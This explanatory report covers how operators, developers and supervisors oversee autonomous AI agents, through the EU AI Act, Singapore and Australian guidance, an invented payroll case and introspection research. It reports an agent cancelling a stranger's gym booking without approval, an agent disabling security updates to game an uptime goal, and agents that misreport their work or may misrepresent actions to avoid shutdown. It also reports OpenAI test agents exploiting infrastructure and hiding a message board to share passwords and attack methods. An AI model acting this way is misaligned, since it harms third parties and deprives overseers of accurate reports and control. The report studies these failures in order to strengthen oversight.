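# The duties of people and organisations that supervise increasingly autonomous AI systems

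## Who operates an AI agent, and what does supervising it involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, rather than only answering questions. Businesses use agents to write code, deal with customers and handle routine office work, and individuals use them for errands. Somebody has to give each agent its task, decide what it may access and answer for what it does. The arrangements for doing this are usually called human oversight. People set limits on the system, watch it, check its work, correct it and, if they must, stop it. A small Australian incident that became public in August 2026 involved most of the parties to such an arrangement and many of the problems that can arise.

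### The gym booking

Andrew Bird, a software developer, was tired of competing for places in popular classes at his gym, so he gave the job to an AI agent. He ran it on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model of the user's choice into an agent, and chose Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Australian broadcaster ABC published the story on 10 August. *Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the event to 30 April.

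The agent used the gym booking system's API, which lets other programs send requests to the system. It found that the API would accept bookings months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent reported that it had cancelled the first person's booking while testing what it could do, which moved Bird up to third. Nobody had told the agent to remove anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, described the removal as something the user "didn't explicitly approve".

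Bird told the agent to put the person back, but it could not. The API rejected bookings and waitlist requests made on another member's behalf, but it did not check who was making a cancellation. The agent could therefore delete a stranger's place but not restore it. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the queue, and apparently nobody told them.

The evidence for this is thin. The database lists two reports, the ABC's and a blog post by Bird, and the company behind the booking software told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Aikido, a security firm, later built an imitation booking system with the same two flaws and ran the same model on it ten times. The agent broke the booking limit in nine runs and cancelled another user's reservation in two, as TechRepublic reported in *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). The researchers never told it to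 exploit a flaw. The test shows that this model can behave this way, but it can't show how common the behaviour is, because it covered only one version of OpenClaw and one invented gym.

### Agent, developer, operator, supervisor

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. Bird's agent had more than one developer. The AI Incident Database names both Anthropic and Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw. The operator is the organisation or person that puts an agent to work under its own authority. The supervisor is the individual whom the operator assigns to oversee the agent. Bird held both of these roles, since there was nobody else to oversee the agent. The gym's software supplier was not a developer, operator or supervisor of the agent, although a flaw in its product made the incident possible.

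In a workplace, the developer, operator and supervisor are usually different parties. Suppose a travel company uses an agent to handle refunds and asks one of its clerks to monitor it. The company is the operator, the clerk is the supervisor, and the developer is a firm that the clerk has probably never spoken to.

A single organisation can also be both developer and operator. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran its own agents in its own test environment, and its researchers were responsible for supervising them. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) recounts how those agents spent weeks exploiting the company's testing infrastructure before they hacked Hugging Face, an AI platform.

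Official guidance often divides the chain into more roles. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, addresses vendors as well as developers and operators. However many roles there are, the operator is whoever decided that the agent should do this work with this access.

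The EU AI Act uses the word "operator" much more broadly. Its definitions, in *Article 3* (European Commission), cover any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, so developers are operators too. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats the term as an overarching category that allows common rules for all these roles while each keeps its own duties.

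The Act's closest term for an operator in the narrow sense is "deployer", a person or body using an AI system under its authority. Its closest term for the developer is "provider", which also covers a firm that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the amended text of July 2026, which has the same three definitions. From here on, this report uses "operator" in the narrow sense except when discussing the Act itself.

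Even "operator" and "deployer" don't match perfectly, because the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If Bird had lived in Lyon and used an agent to book his own gym class, he would not have been a deployer. But he would still have started the agent, and the stranger on the waitlist would still have lost the place.

### What "growing autonomy" can mean

People often say that agents are becoming more autonomous, and AI systems sometimes produce the same statement about themselves. The statement can mean that an agent is able to do more, that somebody has permitted it to do more, or that it does more than anybody permitted. Any one of these can be true without the others, and a supervisor who confuses them will look for the problem in the wrong place.

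A model that can work out from a live API which check is missing is more capable than one that can't, even if no one ever lets it use that skill.

Permission is different, because nothing about the model needs to change: somebody alters a setting. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the work of a Singapore government agency, separates two things that an operator can widen. One is the agent's action-space, meaning the systems it can reach and what it can do there. The other is its freedom to decide its own steps. An agent that could only read the customer database receives the right to edit it, say, or an agent that followed a written procedure now has instructions to use its own judgement. (IMDA keeps the word "autonomy" for the freedom to decide. In the wider sense that most people give it, autonomy is how much an agent does without a human decision, and access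 matters to that as well.)

Some evidence suggests that agents' capability and use change separately. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that among the longest sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the time the agent worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect a jump with each new model if better models were the whole explanation. Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. Presumably some of the growth came from users, who set longer tasks or became more willing to leave the agent alone.

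An agent can also go beyond what it has permission to do, as Bird's did. The Australian Signals Directorate gives another example, in which an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. Engineers call this specification gaming, where the agent achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. It can happen without anyone attacking the system or intending harm. "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful," Bird wrote, in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*.

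Whether the operator authorised a kind of step is a better test of an agent's permission than whether the instructions listed that step. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions did not explicitly outline. Taken literally, that is too broad, because no instruction lists every click and agents are attractive because they work out the steps themselves.

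That test can also be hard to apply. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird's request itself invited a break-in, because he asked for first place on the waitlist when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. The strength of his argument depends on the order of events, and the accounts conflict. The Next Web reports that the agent cancelled the stranger's booking before Bird mentioned the waitlist. TechRepublic and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* report that the cancellation came after he asked about it.

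If the cancellation came first, Roth's argument fails. If it came second, Bird was careless, but asking whether something is possible is still not approving it at a stranger's expense. The API allowed the cancellation, but the permission that matters for oversight has to come from a person with the authority to give it, and neither Bird nor the gym had given any.

An operator can learn what an agent is capable of by consulting the developer's tests and running its own. The operator defines what the agent is allowed to do through settings and instructions, and can find out whether the agent stayed within them only by checking a record of its actions.

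### When the human acts

For the supervisor, the most important difference between forms of oversight is whether the human acts before each step, during the work, or before or after the whole task.

In the strictest form of supervision, usually called "human in the loop", a person approves each action before the agent takes it. Bird's agent followed this procedure when, after the damage, he asked it to tell the software supplier about the flaw. It drafted an email and sent it to him over WhatsApp for approval, and he replied, "Yeah, send it". If the agent had also asked for approval before the cancellation, Bird could have refused. However, an agent supervised this way can work only as fast as a person can review its actions.

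In a looser form, "human on the loop", the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can intervene. For example, someone might let an agent fill an online grocery basket, watch the screen, and take over the mouse when it picks the wrong milk. This works if the mistake unfolds slowly enough to catch and the person notices it in time. Users seem to move towards this form with practice. Anthropic's study found that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through automatically, but also interrupted more often.

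In the remaining form of supervision, the human takes no part in the action itself, but sets limits beforehand and inspects the results afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) calls this anticipatory oversight and illustrates it with a "Secretary Agent" that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If the head of the group had to approve every item, she would be back to handling all her correspondence, with an added approval step, but if she only checked overall patterns occasionally, she would miss a single reply that gave a journalist an unpublished result.

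An operator writes down in advance what the agent must never disclose, which requests it may decline and which messages it must pass to them. Later, they read the logs and the reasons the agent recorded for its choices, and revise the rules.

Baum and colleagues take this idea, which predates AI agents, partly from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people's work changes when machines take over the controls. Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. With an agent, monitoring suffers because close monitoring cancels the benefit of delegating and attention fades over long stretches anyway. More of the supervisor's work then has to go into planning and teaching before the task and learning after it. Baum and colleagues still include intervention, since the rules set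 in advance also specify when the agent must stop and hand over to a person.

Most real arrangements are mixtures. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing and possibly auditing later. At the two middle levels, the agent asks for approval only at certain steps, such as making a payment or deleting a database.

As far as the reports show, Bird used the loosest form of supervision. He gave the agent a goal and read its messages afterwards, but none of them mentions that he set a limit beforehand, which is the most important part of this form. Reading the messages uncovered the problem only after the stranger's place was gone, and further inspection could not restore it.

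### Knowing the work through the agent

The person who must answer for an agent's work often knows about it only from what the agent tells them. Bird learned from the agent that it had cancelled the booking, that he was now third, and that it could not restore the other person. The reports mention no other way he found this out. Because the software supplier isn't commenting, the public also relies largely on the agent's account, second-hand.

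Bird's agent seems to have been frank, even about the harm, but a supervisor can't count on that. Agents sometimes report work they have not done, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. Even honest reports have gaps, because an agent may start secondary tasks or create further agents without the operator seeing it. Its logs can also be so long and repetitive that it is hard to find what matters. The operator still has its legal duties, and the supervisor still has to explain to a customer or an employer what went wrong.

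Experts can also miss what their agents are doing. The agents at OpenAI had found a way to leave messages for later agents inside the company's systems, and they used it to share passwords and methods of attack. Axios reports that OpenAI's researchers wiped this message board while dealing with a server outage, without knowing it was there. Within two days the agents had found another way to communicate.

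## What must the operator do, and what must the developer do?

A supervisor can watch and stop an agent only if the developer has built the tools for it and the operator has given the supervisor the time and authority to use them. The EU AI Act makes this division of labour a legal requirement, but only for some systems and not before December 2027. Until then, operators can follow official guidance, and a few laws already apply.

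### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or its intended use.

Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, where EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI software in a medical device is a typical example. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas including employment, education and the administration of justice. Many agents fit neither description. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but that this alone doesn't make them high-risk. An agent that writes code for a shopping website or one that books gym classes would normally fall outside both categories.

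Under Article 6(3), a system used in a listed area is still exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a later assessment. A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. (The wording is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.) Having a person sign off the result does little to make a system exempt. *Employment Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, or improves on work that a person has already finished.

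The intended use of an agent that can do almost any office task is hard to determine. Article 3 defines "intended purpose" by what the developer puts in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a developer presents a system as suitable for all sorts of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. A developer cannot rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service if its advertising promotes the use that the disclaimer forbids.

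The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the customer using a tool such as Microsoft Copilot determines its specific use, and so defines its intended purpose and may take on the developer's duties. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of intended purpose, which refers only to the developer's own material. The Commission's reading fits the text better, but its guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

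None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues name late technical standards as a key reason for the delay. Companies were supposed to rely on those standards to work out what the Act's general wording requires of them.

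### What the developer must build

Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build oversight measures into the product, such as a screen that holds each payment until someone confirms it. It can also specify measures for the operator to carry out, such as having a second person review unusual cases.

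The article then lists what the system must enable its supervisors to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
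- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "in a safe state" matter a great deal for agents. If someone stops an agent halfway through paying 300 people, 150 of them have no wages. The developer has to work out beforehand what the system should finish, undo or hand over when someone interrupts it. The item on automation bias is much vaguer, and it's difficult to see what a developer can do about that bias beyond providing warnings, training material and a sensible screen layout.

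The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities.

Several neighbouring articles require the developer to provide what the supervisor will need. Article 9 requires the developer to test the system and to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, partly so that the operator can monitor it. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may become dangerous, and the oversight measures. A developer who discovers after the sale that the system breaks the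 rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the affected operators.

### What the operator must do

Article 26 covers the duties of the operator, called the "deployer" in the Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on the Commission's site, sets them out in full.

The operator must take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions, and must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This rules out some common arrangements, such as assigning oversight to an employee who understands the agent but lacks the authority to stop it without finding a manager, or to one who may stop it at any time but lacks support because they also have a full day's work of their own. An employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system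 in the workplace. If the operator controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

Once the system is running, the operator must monitor it according to the instructions and keep any automatic logs the operator controls for at least six months. The operator must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

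If the operator has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use. It must also inform the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, "without undue delay". These duties apply even if the risk is unproven and nobody has been hurt.

After a "serious incident", the operator must also tell the developer immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the developer, it must follow the developer's reporting rules, with the necessary changes. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

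How much oversight this requires of an operator is debatable. Gardhouse and colleagues think it requires very little. On their reading, the developer must design and describe oversight measures, but the operator need not carry them out. They add that an operator monitoring "on the basis of the instructions" can monitor only as well as the instructions allow.

The point about monitoring is right, but the rest of their reading seems too pessimistic. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires operators to follow the instructions. Article 26 also lets operators organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom makes little sense if operators may skip the measures. Still, the Act never states this duty explicitly, and an operator could argue that following instructions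 does not include setting up an elaborate review process. The Commission will have to take a position, because the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* requires it to issue guidelines on applying Articles 25 and 26.

### Duties that already apply

Operators in the EU already have a legal duty before December 2027. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required developers and operators of AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk, to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. The Omnibus weakened this duty. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as best they could, but now they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

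An operator whose agent handles personal data must already comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires an impact assessment where the processing is likely to put people at high risk. Employment law and the rules of regulated industries also apply, since the AI Act does not replace an operator's other obligations.

Outside the EU, the clearest example of mandatory incident reporting is California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which in practice means the largest AI laboratories. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

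The incidents listed in SB 53 include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under this law, only the developer must report the incident. A company that merely uses the model has no duty to report it, even if it notices the problem first.

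### What the guidance adds

The AI Act requires an operator to assign competent people but doesn't specify which department they should come from. Official guidance is more practical on this point and applies to any agent, high-risk or not, but an organisation can ignore it without breaking the law.

Singapore's framework, which IMDA updated to version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, starts from the principle that organisations and people remain accountable for what their agents do. It then suggests how an organisation might divide the work:

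| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Leaders, such as board members and department heads | Set the goals, decide which uses to permit and what data agents may access, and define how staff escalate problems |
| Product teams | Design the agent, test it before launch, monitor it afterwards and teach users how to use it responsibly |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set minimum safeguards, model likely threats and attack the system regularly to find its weaknesses |
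| Users | Attend training, follow the usage policies and report faults promptly |

IMDA recommends that an operator using an outside supplier settle each side's obligations in the contract, particularly on security, performance and data protection. The operator should also ask the supplier to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and to provide technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it used. If a supplier can't provide these, the operator should look for an alternative or give the agent less to do.

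One of the framework's examples comes from the Singapore branch of the accounting firm PwC, which built a system of three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A named owner answers for whether the use is appropriate and whether human oversight is in place. A risk team advises on controls. The development team maintains the system and watches for changes in the underlying model, a task PwC deliberately doesn't leave to end users. The specialists who use the drafts check them before anyone relies on them. The case study gives no evidence on whether this division of responsibilities catches more errors than another would.

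The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published the same month covers a problem that a table of roles can't solve. Suppose one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the details and a third sends the money, and the wrong person gets paid. Because each agent saw only part of the task and the logs are fragmented, it may be impossible to establish which component or design choice caused the error, or to show an inspector that the company followed the rules.

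The agencies tell organisations to settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. Organisations should define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies, clearly assign responsibility for errors, and keep a single record of what agents pass to each other. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when it needs human approval. If an agent asks to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it.

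The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is much more restrictive than the EU's law or Singapore's framework. The AI Act permits high-risk uses on conditions, and IMDA presents as good practice a recruitment system in which agents help to match and rank candidates while people decide whom to shortlist and make the final decisions. The agencies' advice is stricter partly because they are responsible for cyber security and wrote it with government and critical infrastructure in mind, where an intruder who takes over a trusted agent can do enormous damage. A small business might reasonably accept more risk than they recommend, but it should be able to explain why.

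### A payroll agent changes its job

An invented case shows the effect of these rules. Early in 2028, after the Annex III duties have begun to apply, a Dutch haulage company with 300 drivers buys an agent that the vendor advertises for payroll administration and connects it to its payroll system. Each month the agent compares timesheets with rotas, flags missing hours and drafts payslips, which a clerk approves.

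Connecting an agent to payroll does not by itself make it high-risk. It now has access to sensitive data, but it is applying pay rates that people have already set, which looks like a narrow procedural task. If the vendor relies on the Article 6(3) exemption, it has to document that assessment and register the system. The haulage company owes its staff AI literacy measures and must comply with data protection and employment law. It doesn't yet have to follow Article 26. (The six cyber agencies would probably have advised against the whole arrangement, since payroll data is hardly non-sensitive.)

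Six months later, the operations director gives the agent access to fuel records and customer complaints, in addition to the drivers' hours it already has, and tells it to score each driver and set their quarterly bonus. The director has added two data sources and one paragraph of instructions. Nobody has changed the model or bought new software.

The system's new purpose changes the company's legal position. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* lists tools that determine pay or assess performance among the draft's examples of high-risk employment systems. Scoring individual drivers on their work is also profiling, so the exemption no longer applies. Because the company itself made the system high-risk by changing its purpose, Article 25 makes the company the provider.

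Article 25 has the same effect on a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or that substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. The haulage company has done neither, but Article 25 still applies to it because it changed the system's purpose.

The company now has the duties of a developer, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists. It must run a risk management process, write technical documentation, set up a quality management system, put the agent through a conformity assessment, declare that it complies, affix the CE mark and register it. It must also make sure that the agent meets Article 14, so that a supervisor can understand, override and stop it. Because the company still uses the system, it keeps the operator's duties in Article 26 as well. It must appoint a supervisor with real authority, inform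 the drivers and their representatives, and keep the logs. As a private employer, it does not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment, which falls mainly on public bodies and private providers of public services.

The vendor stops being the provider of that specific system. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, it must still cooperate with the new provider by handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the agent can fail, and giving targeted access for testing. But if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system, it doesn't have to do any of this. The haulage company would then have to carry out all of a developer's duties while knowing much less about the agent than its developer does.

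The result could be quite different if the vendor had advertised the same agent as suitable for any business task, including performance reviews. On the Commission's draft reading, the agent would have been high-risk when the vendor sold it, so the vendor would have owed the developer's duties from the start and would keep them. The haulage company would be an operator using the product for an advertised purpose, and would only have to follow Article 26. A director who wants to give an agent a new job should therefore read the vendor's brochure and terms first, and ask a lawyer if the two conflict.

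If the director had done all this in December 2026, none of the high-risk duties would have applied yet, but the drivers would already have had their rights under data protection law. Under IMDA's division of work, the change would have come up for review earlier than under the AI Act. IMDA treats the choice of permitted uses as a leadership decision, and it recommends a formal process for changes because even small ones can have large effects. But many companies won't see a new paragraph of instructions as a change that needs approval.

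### What each side knows

The haulage company and the vendor need each other's information. The vendor knows how it tested the agent, which failures other customers have had and when it plans to replace the underlying model. The company can test the agent on its own records, but it can't easily find a fault that appears once in ten thousand cases. So Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to disclose known limitations, and Article 25 requires the same of a vendor whose customer has taken over its role.

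Many vendors don't have full information about their agents either, because they build them on another company's model, and they can't warn customers about weaknesses they don't know of. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act makes model makers disclose too little for vendors to design the hands-on oversight that Article 14 requires.

The operator knows what the agent is connected to, what staff use it for and what a normal month looks like. A developer can't learn this through more testing in its own offices. Only the haulage company, for example, can tell that a driver's low score reflects three weeks of roadworks rather than bad driving.

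Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small vending-machine shop in its offices. The shop lost money at first, but its results improved substantially months later, with better models and better oversight tools. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Another trial at Anthropic would probably not have revealed these problems.

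Article 26 makes operators report risks and incidents to the developer. These reports are the only way for the developer to learn that an agent which works well for one customer is misbehaving at another. The duty covers only high-risk systems. For every other agent, the operator decides whether to tell the developer, and it may prefer not to disclose its own mistakes.

### What a contract can move

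Contracts can fill many of these gaps, of which access to logs is probably the most important. Each side must keep the logs it controls for a high-risk system, but if the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the operator may control none. A supervisor who doubts the agent's account then has nothing to compare it with. An operator should therefore secure access to the full logs before it signs, along with advance notice of model changes and a named person to call when it needs to stop the agent. Contracts can also divide costs and promise compensation.

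In any case, once the haulage company is the provider, Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with its suppliers specifying the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. A vendor that has ruled out high-risk uses is unlikely to sign. If the company can't meet its duties without the vendor's help, it will have to drop the bonus scheme or find another product.

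A contract generally can't transfer the statutory duties. Article 25 mentions contracts that allocate the obligations differently, but only for a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, not for one that changes a system's purpose. The vendor could promise to prepare the conformity assessment and could owe the company money for doing it badly, but the authorities would still hold the company responsible. The contract also doesn't bind the drivers, who never signed it. Civil liability law determines whether they could claim compensation.

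Operators may also have little say in the contract. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software suppliers in the United States have sometimes pushed the job of managing risks onto their customers, who had less practical control over them. A haulage company with 300 drivers will not negotiate on equal terms with a large AI vendor. The amended Act allows the Commission's AI Office to publish model contract terms, which may help smaller companies, but using them is voluntary.

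### Can anyone follow an agent and stop it in time?

Article 14 seems to be written for a person who watches a system, understands what it is doing and presses a button when it goes wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight doesn't suit agents, because they work faster than people can follow, may start further agents, and make decisions in ways that even experts understand only partly. An automatic kill switch needs a trigger defined in advance, but agents often work in situations that nobody anticipated. Rolling back an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to, which no longer exists once the agent has emailed a customer.

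But oversight need not happen in real time. Article 14 requires effective oversight during use, in proportion to the system's autonomy, and doesn't use the phrase "real time". People can provide some of that oversight by setting limits in advance, which is the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues proposed for their imaginary secretary. The haulage company could let the agent calculate the bonuses but give it no access to the bank, so that no money moves until a person releases it. The supervisor could then prevent a wrong payment without following every step of the agent's reasoning. IMDA similarly recommends that a system refuse an action by default when it can't reach the human who should approve it.

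Limits of this kind also avoid part of the problem with kill switches. Whoever sets a kill switch's trigger has to anticipate the particular thing that goes wrong, whereas an agent without access to the bank can't pay anyone, whatever its reasons. But the operator has to know what the agent's access allows. Andrew Bird didn't know that the gym's booking system would let his agent cancel other people's places, so he would not have known to forbid it.

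The reply works less well for harm that an agent does within its limits. The bonus agent could consistently mark down drivers who work nights without any forbidden access, and each score may look reasonable on its own. A stop button would be little use, because nobody would know when to press it. Someone has to compare many drivers' scores afterwards and have the authority to correct them. Article 14 allows for this, since it requires that supervisors be able to detect anomalies and reverse the system's output.

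Advance limits can't replace the article's other requirements. Supervisors must still be able to monitor and interrupt the agent, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Gardhouse and colleagues are right that this will sometimes be technically very difficult, but the Act does not excuse a developer for that reason. If nobody can oversee an agent effectively in a high-risk use, the developer may not lawfully sell it for that use.

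## What does it show when a system says it is becoming more autonomous?

Suppose the haulage company's payroll agent ends its September summary by stating, unprompted, that it now handles more cases on its own judgement than it did in the spring. The clerk who supervises it can't tell from the wording whether this is a warning, filler or a correct description of a setting the operations director changed in May. Agents also misreport the tasks they have done, but this claim is about the agent itself, and the clerk has to work out where it came from.

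### Where the remark could come from

The agent may be describing a real change, because the company may have widened the agent's permissions or the vendor may have replaced the underlying model. The agent can report a new permission without any self-knowledge, since the text it receives at the start of a session normally lists its tools and instructions. Either change leaves a dated record outside the agent, such as an entry in the settings history or a release notice from the vendor.

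Changes in an agent's memory are harder to spot, since they can happen without anyone touching a setting. An agent that keeps notes from month to month might record that the clerk always approves corrections under €50, and then stop asking about them, even though its permissions haven't changed. The note is evidence of the change, but the clerk can check it only if they know where the agent stores its notes.

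The agent may also have based the remark on its own logs. If it asked for approval 60 times in March and 15 times in August, it could reasonably infer that it had become more independent. The session record would then show that it opened the logs before writing the remark, and the clerk could repeat the count. Even if the count was right, the inference could still be wrong if fewer drivers worked overtime in August and the agent had less to ask about.

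A language model could produce this claim even if it were untrue, because people constantly write that AI is becoming more autonomous and models learn from vast amounts of such writing. Nobody can trace one sentence back to the texts that produced it, but this explanation can be tested. If it is right, the claim will probably be vague, without dates or examples, and the same model will generate similar claims in a fresh session where it has no logs or memory. If a copy installed this morning generates the claim that it has been growing more independent for months, the same claim from an older copy is poor evidence too.

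Finally, the earlier conversation may have prompted the claim. Perhaps the director spent twenty messages praising the agent's initiative and asking whether it still needed a supervisor, which the transcript would show. The clerk can ask the last question again after a neutral conversation, repeating the test several times because answers vary, and see whether the agent still makes the claim.

A system's statement that it is becoming more autonomous can have more than one cause. For example, the system may be describing a new permission in wording it learned in training. The settings are therefore worth checking even if the transcript seems to explain the whole statement.

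When a system says it is becoming more autonomous, many people would assume that it examined its own internal state and found that it had changed. Researchers have tested whether language models can do anything like this.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

Introspection is hard to test by conversation, because a model that has read many descriptions of self-examination can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore set four conditions that a model's description of its own internal state must meet:

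- accuracy, meaning that the description is true;
- grounding, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different description (a model that calls itself a transformer is right, but only because training taught it the phrase);
- internality, meaning that the state influences the description inside the model, without the model first reading its own output;
- metacognitive representation, meaning that the model has registered something about its state before putting it into words. If an experimenter stimulates a model to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word, it has only blurted the word out.

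An agent that infers its growing independence from its logs fails the third condition, but this hardly matters for the clerk. A claim based on logs is more useful than one based on introspection because somebody else can check it.

To test models against these conditions, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used a technique called concept injection. A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it prepared to answer "Tell me about" a given word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might plant "thoughts" in its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added this difference to one layer's activations while the model answered. Because Lindsey had chosen the concept, the model's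 answer could be checked against it.

In one example, the injected concept came from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported something to do with loudness or shouting. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept word, and named the right concept. Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and injection strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement.

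In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Lindsey stresses that the model usually fails, and says that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

A supervisor's situation is closer to a variant of the experiment in which Lindsey did not explain injections and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials with no injection and in 42% with one. But only 2 of the 50 answers given under injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept. An unprompted report of inner change is therefore much weaker evidence than the main result implies. Opus 4.1 was the newest model Lindsey tested, and later models may well do better.

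### Three reasons for doubt

In Lindsey's original trials, "someone changed my activations" was true exactly when "something here is odd" was true, so a model could pass by detecting oddity in general. To address this, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged.

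Singh and colleagues could not run Claude this way, so they used open models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only possible answers were that an injection had occurred or that nothing had happened. Both also labelled gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

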